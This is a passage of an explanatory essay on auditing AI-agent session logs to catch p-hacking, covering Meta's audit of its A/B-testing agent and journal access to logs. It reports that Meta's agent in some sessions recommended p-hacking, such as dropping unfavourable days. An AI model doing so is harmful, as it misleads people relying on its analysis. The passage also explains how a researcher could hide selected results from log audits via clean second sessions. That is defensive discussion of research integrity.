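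Logs also vary in how easy they are to read. *DiscoveryAgent* (2026) tested audits of 50 claims from each of three research agents. Auditors were less accurate on the two outside systems, one of which had left its code, outputs and chat records in a single unstructured folder. However, a different auditor checked those two systems, so the logs may not explain the difference. Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) say that the field still has no standard procedure for log analysis, and suggest a common one in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*.

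### Meta's audit of its own experiments

Meta already reads its logs for p-hacking. The company tests product changes with A/B tests, which show two versions to different groups of users and compare the results. Its staff can ask an AI agent to retrieve and interpret those results. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) reports that in some sessions the agent recommended p-hacking, such as removing readings from unfavourable days.

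Some users asked fairly openly for help getting a significant result. One wanted to know whether there was "any 7-day period" in which the result was significant. Another said that removing a certain date would make the result significant and asked the agent to look for valid reasons to remove it.

Meta now audits completed sessions for three practices: searching across measures or time periods for a significant result, adding exclusions after seeing the data, and extending an experiment after seeing its results. The audit allows unlimited searching when staff are tracking down a fault, but decisions to launch a product should rest on the measures, success criteria and duration that the team fixed before the experiment began.

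Daley and colleagues do not report how many problems the audit finds or how often it is wrong. The audit's distinction would still suit research well, since exploring data is harmless if the paper reports the result as exploratory. Meta also has an advantage over any journal because it runs the agent, keeps the logs and employs the people who use it.

### Who holds the logs?

Authors and AI companies hold the session logs, and journals have no copy. A university can seize records in a misconduct case, but usually only after someone makes a credible allegation.

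A journal could require logs for publication, as some economics journals do with data and code. Luo and colleagues recommend this for research that AI systems conduct on their own, and want journals to audit the logs. Bertran and colleagues ask only that authors publish their exact prompts, which are short enough for a reviewer to read and would expose a direct instruction to find support. A more careful author could instead phrase the request as a search for a valid reason, as Meta's employee did.

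The harder problem is that a journal cannot tell whether a log includes every analysis the researcher ran. She could let an agent run 100 specifications, choose one, then open a new session and ask for that specification alone. The second log would be unedited and would show a single planned analysis. She could also run the first session on a personal account or with another company's agent.

Storing logs with the AI company or the university would make them harder to edit, but would not reveal sessions run elsewhere. For restricted datasets, data holders could capture more of those sessions by requiring researchers to do all their analysis on a server that records it. That would not work for a public survey, which anyone can download and analyse in private.

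### The 99 missing results

The test paper uses a public survey, so an editor could have agents build a reference distribution for roughly $100. An expert would first need to decide which specifications make sense. The m-value would probably flag the paper if the author had reported the most extreme of her 100 results, but probably not if she had chosen a less extreme one that still supported her belief.

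A flag would give the editor a reason to ask for the session log, but it would not prove that she had selected the result, because an honest researcher who ran one unusual specification would get the same m-value. Replaying the agent could help if the author had accepted its recommendation without looking at the other results, but not if she had compared all 100 and chosen one herself.

The editor could tell from the original log whether the agent had run unreported analyses. But if she instead sent the log of a second session, in which the agent ran only the published specification, the editor would find nothing wrong.
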